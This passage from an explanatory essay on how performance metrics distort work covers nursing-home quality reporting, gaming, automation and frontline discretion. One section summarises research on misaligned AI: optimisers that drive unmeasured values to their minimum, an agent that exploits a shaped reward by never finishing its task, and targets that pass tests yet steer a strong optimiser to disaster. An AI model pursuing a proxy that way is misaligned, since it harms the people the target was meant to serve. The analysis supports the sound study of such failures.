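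The encouraging letter raised output by 9.4% over the baseline and, in the same kind of regression, did not significantly change the defect rate. Workers could apparently produce somewhat more without getting careless, but they became careless when the pay incentive was for quantity alone.

The bonus affected workers on a flat hourly wage most. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers who already earned piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again reported a statistically significant trade-off only for flat-wage workers. They speculate that this is because piece-rate workers were already close to their limit.

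In the model, a worker on piece rates has already shifted effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus shifts less. This smaller effect does not show that piece rates protect quality. Likewise, an organisation that has rewarded one metric for years may see no harm when it increases the reward, because the harm happened earlier.

Even after subtracting defects, the factories' output rose in every version of the analysis, so by this measure the bonus did more good than harm. That is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, under which rewards are inadvisable only when the unmeasured loss is large enough. A few more badly packed clocks matter little compared with a big rise in output, and a customer can return a clock. A 16% rise in the calls a screener handles would do much less to make up for missing a few more frightened callers.

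Other experiments have found no trade-off. According to Hong and colleagues' review, teachers in Kenya and India who were paid more for better results improved the rewarded results without harming the others. Hossain and List, two of these researchers, had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of these factories on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and quality did not fall. In a well-known American case, a company paid its windscreen installers piece rates but required them to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense. Hong and colleagues suspect that many studies miss the problem because workers know someone is watching the unrewarded part of their work.

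### Two answers from nursing homes

A public score can motivate a nursing home as a bonus would. Since 2002 the US government has published quality measures for individual homes on a website called Nursing Home Compare, and families use them to choose a home. The scores cover only some aspects of care, so a home that wants to attract residents has a reason to concentrate on those aspects.

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found the pattern the model predicts for competing tasks. After the policy began, scores improved on the measures the government published and deteriorated on those it did not. Consumer demand became sensitive to changes in the published measures, which gave homes a financial reason to care about them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the inputs they used to provide quality, and interpreted the result as homes moving effort between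 aspects of care without necessarily improving care overall.

Charities also respond to this pressure, since a manager can want a good score without wanting profits. In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that non-profit homes responded as strongly as commercial ones. Care improved on the disclosed measures and got worse on the less disclosed ones.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) found a more hopeful result. They studied 13,683 US nursing facilities and found that reported and unreported care both improved on average, but unreported care stagnated or got worse in facilities with low scores.

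The two studies may differ because better staffing can improve both measured and unmeasured care. A home can raise its published score by hiring another nurse or training the ones it has. A nurse who comes to check a resident for pressure sores may also notice that he has become confused, even if the government publishes no measure of confusion. But a home with no money for staff, or no manager able to reorganise the work, can improve the published measures only by taking time from something else.

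Suppose the caseworker's office responds to the new metric by adding four hours of hired help to her ten-hour day, so that processing gets eight hours and listening gets six. The metric is 8, the same as when she listened for only two hours, but the value is 48 instead of 16. Anyone comparing offices by the metric would rank this office equal to one that neglects its clients.

If this account is right, average unreported care can rise or fall depending on how many homes add resources and how many only rearrange them. This would also explain why Werner, Konetzka and Kruse found the problem in low-scoring facilities, if those have the least to spare. Lu's finding on inputs fits too, because care can get worse when a home keeps the same number of nurses but changes their priorities. But the explanation remains an inference. The studies' results may also differ because they measured different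 kinds of unreported care. A proper test would compare homes that hired staff with similar homes that did not.

If this is right, a published score will do the most damage in struggling homes. They face the same public embarrassment over a bad score as well-funded homes, but are less able to respond by improving care generally, and their residents are probably already getting worse care.

### When only the number improves

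Nurses who postpone other care to meet a waiting-time target crowd out that care, but patients do wait less, so the metric is accurate. Gaming raises the metric without improving the work it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. They present this as a distortion that testing can cause, but it differs from their main example, in which teachers drill basic skills at the expense of creative thinking but do teach those skills.

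Providers can also improve a score by changing whom they serve. In testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, Lu (2023) distinguished "cherry picking", in which medical providers select patients who will improve their scores, from "teaching to the test", in which they neglect undisclosed aspects of quality. A nursing home that turns away frail applicants may accurately report fewer injuries even though its care has not improved.

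Researchers need a second record of the same events to detect false or missing reports. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, used hospital claims as that record. When a nursing-home resident goes to hospital, the home must complete an assessment that includes serious falls and pressure ulcers. The hospital separately records why it admitted the patient. Sanghavi and Chen matched the two records for 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported 60.0% of the 98,669 hospital stays for falls with major injury and 67.7% of the 39,894 stays for severe pressure ulcers.

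The missing reports affected the published scores. Some homes reported fewer than half of their serious falls, and others reported at least 80%. Residents of the two groups went to hospital after such falls at nearly the same rate, 1.2 and 1.3 stays per 100 residents respectively. Yet the published fall measure, on which a lower number looks better, averaged 2.63 for the homes that reported least and 3.71 for those that reported most. The homes that reported least also had a higher average star rating for quality of care, 3.69 against 3.52 out of 5, but they did worse on the parts of the rating that drew on inspections and staffing.

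These figures do not prove that homes lied. A home with too few nurses may just keep poor records, and the homes that reported the fewest falls did have fewer registered-nurse hours per resident. States where homes reported more of their falls also tended to be states where homes reported fewer of their pressure ulcers, whereas one might expect the two reporting rates to rise and fall together if dishonest homes were hiding everything. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of how nursing homes respond to ratings, found little evidence that too little hiring or ineffective hiring could explain a lack of real improvement. It calls false reporting "a strong possibility" but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence.

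Many nursing homes seem to improve both their care and their reporting. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Many nursing homes work to improve resident care* (2020) describes interviews and observations at 12 homes in three states. Eleven had changed how they collected or reported data to raise their scores, and ten had also made more demanding clinical changes, such as adding telehealth services. A change in data collection may be honest, since a home that mistakenly recorded too many infections should correct its records. Even so, Tetyana Shippee, one of the researchers, thought it would be a mistake to give self-reported measures more weight in the star ratings, as many providers wanted.

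This also makes the studies of public reporting harder to interpret. If homes supply the figures themselves, some of the improvement on published measures may reflect misreporting rather than better care. Homes have less reason to overstate their performance on measures that nobody publishes, so the decline that Lu found in unreported care is harder to attribute to misreporting than the improvement in reported care.

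External inspection removes the home's control over the figures, but homes can still prepare for it. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing homes, found that homes responded strongly to a central quality inspection and that nearly all of the responses disappeared as soon as it ended. The care that the inspectors saw was real but temporary. Their ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, perhaps because good homes also prepare well. A family could therefore use the ratings to choose between two homes, but not to learn what care is usually like in either.

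Organisations need different remedies for gaming and crowding out. Comparing reports with hospital claims would expose the unreported falls, but a similar audit would not help a caseworker's clients if she had processed every case she claimed. The audit might even leave them worse off, because a manager who now trusts the metric may attach a larger bonus to it. To detect crowding out, someone has to look at the unmeasured work, as the secret inspectors did in Fujian.

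Even telling staff that someone will look at their work may help maintain its quality. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* that paid referees to submit their reviews before a deadline. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, remained as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

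## How automation strengthens the pull of the measure

A caseworker who gets a bonus for closing files will usually still listen to her clients a little, out of habit, pride or liking for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model relies on the assumption that people willingly do some unrewarded work like this. Software has no such motives, so it improves an outcome missing from its target only by accident. Organisations also tend to automate work they already measure first, because automation is easiest to build and test there. Once that work is automated, the output that managers count can grow much faster than the results they want.

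### Software with an incomplete target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete target does harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as safety, speed and courtesy, and always prefers more of each. Her satisfaction is *U*(*s*), where *s* lists the level of every attribute. Resources are limited. The function *C*(*s*) measures how much a combination of attributes uses up and rises with every attribute, and only combinations with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

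The person cannot change the world herself. She gives a machine a target that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until it can no longer raise its score.

By Theorem 1, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target. This would increase the machine's score, so it could not have settled there.

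The proof holds whichever attributes the designer left out and however the machine searches, but it requires every attribute to compete for the same resources. It therefore doesn't cover cases where neglecting the omitted attribute would save nothing, as when a nurse who comes to check for pressure sores notices that the resident is confused.

A floor may also be tolerable. If the least courteous service a parcel depot can give is a curt but correct answer, its customers will survive. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for real damage. Choose any level of satisfaction, however low. Optimising any incomplete target will eventually push satisfaction below that level if two conditions hold:

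- For every level *u*, the possible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad, so endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for endless losses in another.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more to achieve than the last. It is also necessary, because without it a machine can pursue at least one incomplete target for ever while satisfaction keeps returning to an acceptable level. As for the second condition, the floor in child protection is very low because a child can die.

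Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the target, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

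Suppose that none of the four attributes can fall below zero and that their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5, since 4 × 5² = 100. A machine that maximises revenue plus engagement quality will end with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

The total does not fall that far. The table follows the machine from an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being, assuming the machine treats the two attributes in each pair alike.

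| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Target score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimisation | 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the score reaches 10, it rises together with the total, so a short trial would make the target look sound. After that, every gain in the score lowers the total. A weak optimiser that got stuck at 10 would serve the designers better than a strong one that reached 14.1. (If the service had started with a total of 10, even the strong one would have improved it.)

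Something similar could happen with staff rotas. A manager who wants shorter waits on a nurse phone line might trim the gaps between calls by trial and error, and stop when the nurses complain. Scheduling software that compares millions of rotas could remove all the time nurses had used to ring worried callers back, unless a rule protected it. A risk score, by contrast, changes nothing until someone acts on it. The theorems apply to the score and the agency together, and they apply better the more closely the agency follows the score.

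A target can also fail because it rewards a step towards the goal as if the step were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits a long time for a chance to take a step that brings a small loss but leads to a large reward, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the wait averages 100 rounds, the step loses 1 point and the reward is 100. An agent that always continues to the reward gains about 0.97 points per round. If the designer encourages the step by scoring it as a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 1, continuing to the reward scores about 1.03 per round, but staying at the step for ever scores 5. A strong optimiser therefore stays there and actually loses 1 point per round, the worst possible result. Job-centre software that earned credit for each week a client spent on a training course might keep clients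 on courses for much the same reason.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a target very close to what people want is not guaranteed to be safe. They represent states of the world as points in a bounded space and give each a true value from 0 to 1, which varies continuously. A target passes the designer's test if it differs from the true value by more than a set tolerance in less than a set share of sampled states. However strict the test, at least one target passes it and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst state. One such target matches the true values except for an added spike at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never samples it.

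In a simpler example of theirs, two trains approach a junction with two switches. One of the four possible settings causes a crash. A target that matches people's judgements of the other three settings but gives the crash the highest score is right in 75% of cases, yet an optimiser that follows it will crash the trains.

This result shows that a disastrous target exists, but not how often anyone would end up with one. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural. They expect most natural targets that pass a strict test to serve people well, but they have not proved this.

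### Revising the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let the person change the target at regular intervals. Each time, she picks the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra satisfaction she gets from an attribute per unit of resources it uses. In the content example, an attribute at level *sᵢ* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*sᵢ*), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start of the table those are revenue and engagement quality, which the designers rightly chose as the target. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally sensitive and it is time to switch the machine off, but the designers kept the original target.

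The method guarantees improvement only if the machine is not wasteful, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps raise its score. A wasteful machine could destroy any amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe response to the worst such machine is to switch it off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. Another remedy is to prevent it from changing the omitted attributes at all, so that every gain in a suitably built target is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody can list those attributes.

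Both remedies need information that an organisation may not have. In the model, the person sees the level of every attribute at each revision, including those outside the target. An agency that left an attribute out of its target because it could not measure it will not find that attribute in its own data later. It has to ask the people who can see it, and on a hotline those are mostly the screeners.

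### Work that is cheap to do and costly to check

Software is easier to build for a task with a clear measure of success, because designers can train and test it against that measure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that organisations can industrialise any task they can reduce to a metric, however prestigious it used to be. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly software that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In their model, the limit on automation is the cost of checking the results.

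They give each task *i* two costs. The cost to automate it is

*c*ₐ(*i*) = *Hᵢ* ÷ (computing power × knowledge),

where *Hᵢ* is the task's complexity, and knowledge includes both public knowledge and the firm's own data. The cost to verify the result is

*c*ᵥ(*i*) = *w* × *tᵢ* ÷ *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *tᵢ* is how long it takes for the true outcome to emerge, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years. Experienced people check faster but also earn more, so employing them may not make checking any cheaper.

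An organisation can afford to automate a task if *c*ₐ is below the cost of human labour, and to verify it if *c*ᵥ is below the most it would pay for checking. These two conditions divide work into four kinds, which Catalini and colleagues name as follows. The examples are invented.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: confirming that a form is complete | Runaway risk zone: deciding which hotline calls to dismiss |
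| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: calming a patient for a blood test | Pure tacit zone: earning a family's trust over several years |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that an organisation can afford to automate minus the share it can afford to verify. If software could do 70 of an agency's 100 tasks for less than its staff cost, and the agency could afford to check 50, the gap would be 20 percentage points. But more than 20 automated tasks may go unchecked, because the 50 checkable tasks may include some that only people can do. If there are 10 of those, the agency can check 40 of the 70 automated tasks, leaving 30 unchecked.

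Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking still takes people's time. They also expect organisations to use software in the runaway risk zone, because an organisation gets the output straight away, while the errors may harm other people or go unnoticed. An agency that dismisses a hotline call, for example, avoids an investigation today and may never learn whether the child was in danger.

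This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of any workplace. The widening gap follows from assumptions about how the two costs will change, and better tools could make checking cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues recommend such tools but warn against relying on one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors.

Automation can also make a measure less informative about the person it describes. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest, such as a hiring test, in which people divide their effort between creative work and rule-based work. Creative effort raises performance more for able people, while AI makes rule-based effort more productive for everyone. The judge sees only the combined performance. This reveals ability when AI is weak, because able people do better, but once AI is strong enough, everyone puts all their effort into rule-based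 work and the result no longer reveals anything about their ability.

Qiu and colleagues tested the first half of this on machine-learning competitions held before ChatGPT appeared. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones and about the same number of routine ones. The collapse under strong AI is still a prediction. If it is correct, managers who judge caseworkers by their written assessments have reason to worry, because software can give every assessment the polish that used to suggest careful work.

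### More code than working software

Software development offers the best evidence on what happens to a count when automation lets people do the counted work with little effort. Programmers' tools record almost every step of their work, so researchers can compare activity at one stage with results at the next, although programmers do not deal with the public as nurses do.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

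The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues checked whether developers were gaming the measure, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Developers did not appear to be splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Nor did trivial changes seem to explain the rise, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase also began when each developer started using AI, whereas a response to pressure would have begun when the company announced the target to everyone.

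Problems appeared in review, which the target did not count. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

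A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The count of merged pull requests reflected the gain in speed but not the increase in unreviewed pull requests.

Whether the change did harm is unclear. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. But these short-term signs can miss security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an especially favourable setting for AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, and developers chose when to adopt them. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI increased an individual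 developer's output 1.46-fold, well short of the raw doubling.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work to stages closer to the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increase at each stage for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer.

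| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Together, all the tools, including autonomous agents, increased commits by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes any effect of autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. A manager who judged the tools by commits would overstate the gain in releases sixfold.

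Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They fit a standard production function to the autocomplete figures. With their fitted values, if the previous stage's output grows by a factor of *x* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

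(0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Tripling the code gives a factor of 1.53. Even unlimited code gives only 1.59, because someone still has to decide what belongs in the product. The formula is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, but it explains why greatly increasing the output of one stage adds so little to the final result. A child-protection agency could expect something similar if software tripled the number of case summaries while the same investigators visited the same number of homes.

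More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data are insufficient to tell which.

Other estimates suggest a wide gap between the use of AI and its results. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6%.

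The tools are still useful, since 30% more releases is a large gain by the standards of most workplace technology. The risk is that managers will reward the stage that grew most and cut the human work that now limits the rest, such as review, because it looks slow by comparison.

### When software can read the notes

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI also expands what an organisation can measure, by turning material without a set format into data. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used a language model to identify creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 contestants' scripts, and checked the results against human judgments and other models. Researchers previously had to rely on crude substitutes for effort, such as hours worked.

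Software that analysed years of hotline notes and recorded calls would be a serious answer to the complaint that scores are incomplete. It would capture much of the evidence in the frightened neighbour's call that now goes unrecorded. The agency could then test whether such calls end in harm more often, which would be better than either trusting the screener's impression or ignoring it.

However, software can recover only what someone wrote down or said near a microphone. If a screener recognises a caller as a landlord with a grudge and types "no concerns", the record still lacks the reason for her decision. Software that reads notes better also cannot supply the missing outcomes of dismissed calls.

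Measuring more attributes also doesn't settle how much each one should count. Cross and colleagues show that a target can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad result if it gives them the wrong weights. They imagine software that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. In the content example, suppose the designers measure all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The machine then reaches a total of about 12.8, worse than the 14.1 it reached when they left two attributes out.

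Caseworkers who know that software will score their notes may also start to write for the software, and leave out vague suspicions they would once have recorded for a colleague. The notes may then become less useful to the people who read them, even as the agency extracts more data from them.

Using software to detect fear in callers' voices would also increase surveillance. In the earlier example, the screener heard fear in 50 of 1,000 calls. For software to detect it, the agency would have to record and analyse all 1,000 calls, including the 950 in which the caller's voice gave no sign of fear. Managers could also use the recordings to measure screeners' tone, pauses and speed. Callers who fear a violent relative or distrust the authorities may say less on a recorded line or decide not to ring. The agency would have trouble noticing the missing calls because it would have no recordings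 of them.

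## What happens to frontline work and to discretion

Child-protection screeners and benefits caseworkers are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the help or penalties they get. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that these workers make public policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases, and their rules don't quite fit, so they develop routines for coping, and those routines become the policy that citizens experience. A law may promise grants to poor students, for example, but an official has to decide whether a shopkeeper with no proper accounts is poor.

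### From the counter to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace how computers changed two areas of Dutch government, one of which was student grants. The officials who awarded the grants knew most of the applicants, sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on, and estimated parents' incomes when their accounts were inadequate. They also made decisions few people would defend today. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

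The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s and only stored information and printed decisions. But printed decisions need standard wording, so officials had to sort cases into standard categories, assess them in a standard way and collect the same facts about everyone. Bovens and Zouridis see a general mechanism here, in which automating one step requires an organisation to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

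Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of organisation:

- In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker decides and the computer keeps records.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases, but the forms and decision trees on their screens settle most of the outcome.
- In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases. The remaining staff design and run the software, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

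Traffic fines changed more suddenly. A Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver used to choose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider the circumstances. From 1990, cameras recorded most offences and a collection agency's computer sent out fixed fines. Under the new law, drivers could no longer get a fine reduced by proving that a road sign had been missing.

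When decisions are automated, designers and legal staff still have to interpret the rules, but they do so before any case arrives. They decide how to define a vague term and which cases count as the same. For instance, the people who wrote the student-grant software built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A designer's misreading affects every applicant rather than one caseworker's clients, but because the error is uniform, one court ruling can lead to a correction for everybody.

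The Dutch agencies have since automated further. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, mainly because software had flagged possible fraud or data were missing. The engineers' discretion seemed to have grown since 2000, because small teams now proposed changes continually and managers only approved them. Data analysts had joined the engineers and decided which kinds of case to treat as risky, without handling any individual case.

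Both studies concern large agencies that apply detailed rules to many similar cases. A rule such as "if the child is under 18, pay the benefit" is easy to program, but a law that requires an official to weigh several interests is not. Zouridis and colleagues make no claims about police, social work, schools or courts.

### Whether discretion shrinks or moves

Software that learns from past cases can also take on decisions for which nobody has written an if-then rule. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) define artificial discretion as the use of artificial intelligence to make or assist decisions that would otherwise need an official's judgment. They compare people and software task by task, since one job may include both routine and difficult decisions. In their view, artificial discretion can cost less, handle far more cases and sometimes produce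 better decisions, but it raises concerns about fairness and whether managers can control it.

The term can make the software sound more independent than it is, because people still choose its target and cut-offs. Whoever set Allegheny County's high-risk cut-off at 18 chose the default for thousands of families without speaking to any of the callers.

Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion rather than simply reducing it, and can give frontline staff more. One of their examples is SALER, software that flags possible financial irregularities in public contracts in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat an alert as a starting point, can dismiss it, and tell the IT staff when a risk indicator needs changing. The software does the routine searching, which leaves civil servants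 more time to judge what it finds. But inspectors reported struggling to understand the model's logic and being unsure who was responsible. The paper is conceptual and uses its cases as illustrations, so it shows that staff can keep their discretion but not how often they do.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Bovens and Zouridis also think discretion moves, in their case to designers. The dispute is over how much stays with frontline staff, which depends partly on what counts as discretion. Goldsmith and Yang are concerned with the discretion that an organisation's rules grant, while much of the earlier research relies on asking workers how much discretion they feel they have.

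*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 review of 21 case studies by Putri and Syahrina, describes software that sorted unemployed people into categories at Poland's job centres. Caseworkers had the authority to override the software but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. This figure does not by itself show that they had lost their discretion, because they may have agreed with the software in the other cases or had reasons to keep quiet.

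When frontline staff lose discretion, it also matters who gains it. In Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, the law is so strict that officials have nothing to interpret, so legislators have made the choices in public. In Poland, the software applied criteria that were not in the legislation, such as a person's motive for registering and willingness to commute long distances. Jobseekers may never learn who chose the questions in a scoring system, whereas they can vote against the legislators who wrote a harsh law.

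Frontline staff still exercise some discretion that managers can't see. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study of Dutch subsidies in which the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much judgment went into them. A manager who looks only at such records may conclude that the work is simpler than it is and automate it.

### Differences between sectors

Putri and Syahrina compare five sectors. The table summarises their findings.

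| Sector | Studies | Usual role of the software | Effect on frontline discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment services | 4 | Sorts jobseekers, and its result stands unless someone intervenes | Strongly reduced |
| Welfare and public health | 13 | Scores cases or suggests decisions, while staff handle exceptions | Reduced |
| Permits, licences and inspections | 2 | Checks or ranks cases before an official decides | Supported, but partly reduced |
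| Courts | 1 | Helps paralegals prepare files for a judge | Supported, but partly reduced |
| Policing and security | 1 | Gives advice that officials may ignore | Largely unchanged |

As in the account of the Dutch agencies, discretion shrank most where staff were already sorting people into standard groups. In Sweden's public employment service, officials formally made the final decision, but the service strongly restricted departures from the software's recommendation. Dutch security officials, who work with incomplete and changing information, insisted that their own judgment should prevail and resisted becoming "rubber stampers".

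But the last two rows of the table are each based on one study, and the review covered only open-access articles in English from a single database. Results also vary within a sector. Portuguese employment staff kept most of their discretion, but they might have kept less with a better system. They apparently kept it because their software was immature, poorly integrated into their work and dependent on data from 2009 and 2010.

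Several Swedish municipalities process applications for social assistance with robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps. Putri and Syahrina emphasise that it reduced direct contact with applicants and so the chance to learn about their circumstances, while Goldsmith and Yang emphasise that in Malmö it freed time for more frequent follow-up meetings. Both may be right, because an office can remove a conversation at the application stage and add one later. Managers decide whether to add the later conversation, and they could instead use the saved time to employ fewer caseworkers.

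### The changed working day

A frontline job can change a great deal even if software makes none of the decisions. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) describes a study of a dashboard at Rotterdam's Work and Income department, where work coaches help unemployed people find jobs. The dashboard showed each coach's clients, when the coach had last contacted them and what was missing from their records. It could also filter clients by characteristics such as education, so that coaches could match them to vacancies. In September and October 2021, researchers interviewed 34 staff, including 16 coaches, and observed seven meetings. The dashboard was new and the pandemic had raised caseloads, so some of the difficulties may have been temporary.

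More of the job became data entry. Managers sent out weekly lists of missing data, and some coaches spent their first meeting with a client filling in the fields, including ones they thought useless for that person, and waited until the second meeting to find out what the client needed. Coaches who saw personal contact as the core of the job estimated that administration linked to the dashboard took 70–80% of their time. The office was also understaffed, with about 120 clients per coach, when coaches considered 80 manageable.

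Nurses report something similar. In August 2026, the market-research firm Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 63% of them said AI tools had added new tasks without removing old ones. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The survey also relied on nurses' own accounts of their work, without observing wards or including a comparison group. It can therefore help identify likely problems, but its percentages are poor estimates for nurses in general.

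Missing data can affect staffing too. Advisory Board (2024) reported a survey of more than 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that has criticised these tools. Half said their employer used algorithms to work out from electronic records how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of that half, 69% said their own assessments differed from the software's. The software relies on nurses to update records in real time, which respondents called unrealistic with their workloads. It may therefore underestimate how much nursing a ward needs when the nurses there are too busy to update the records.

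Software also influences the order in which staff do things. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes the night shift of a fictional nurse called Susan, which combines the experiences of real nurses. She is checking on one patient when a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Earlier in the week, she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling system that had put her on the shift. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. The composite illustrates the interruptions but can't show how many nurses have such a night.

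In the Black Book survey, 52% of nurses said they had changed the order of their work. TechTarget describes this result both as nurses changing "the timing of documentation or sequence of care" to avoid negative flags and as nurses changing the sequence of care to meet clinical targets. Typing a note earlier may not harm patients, but postponing pain relief to complete a timed check may harm them a lot. The first description covers both, so the figure does not show how many nurses changed the care itself.

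The problem is harsher for drivers who work through apps. In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place*, a commentary that draws on her interviews with workers, Enriquez (2023) imagines a driver whose app sends her down a road she knows is hazardous. If she avoids it, she may get a warning or a lower rating, and she can lose the job if she gets enough of these. If she follows the route, she may damage her car, and she has to pay for the repairs. Often she has no human manager to explain this to. Enriquez says her research found that most workers who lose such jobs do so for disobeying "optimized" instructions, but she gives no figures.

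Staff who can explain their decisions have to spend time doing so. In the Black Book survey, 57% of nurses said they produced extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI. A nurse who overrides the software therefore has to do extra work even when she is right, while following it usually requires no explanation.

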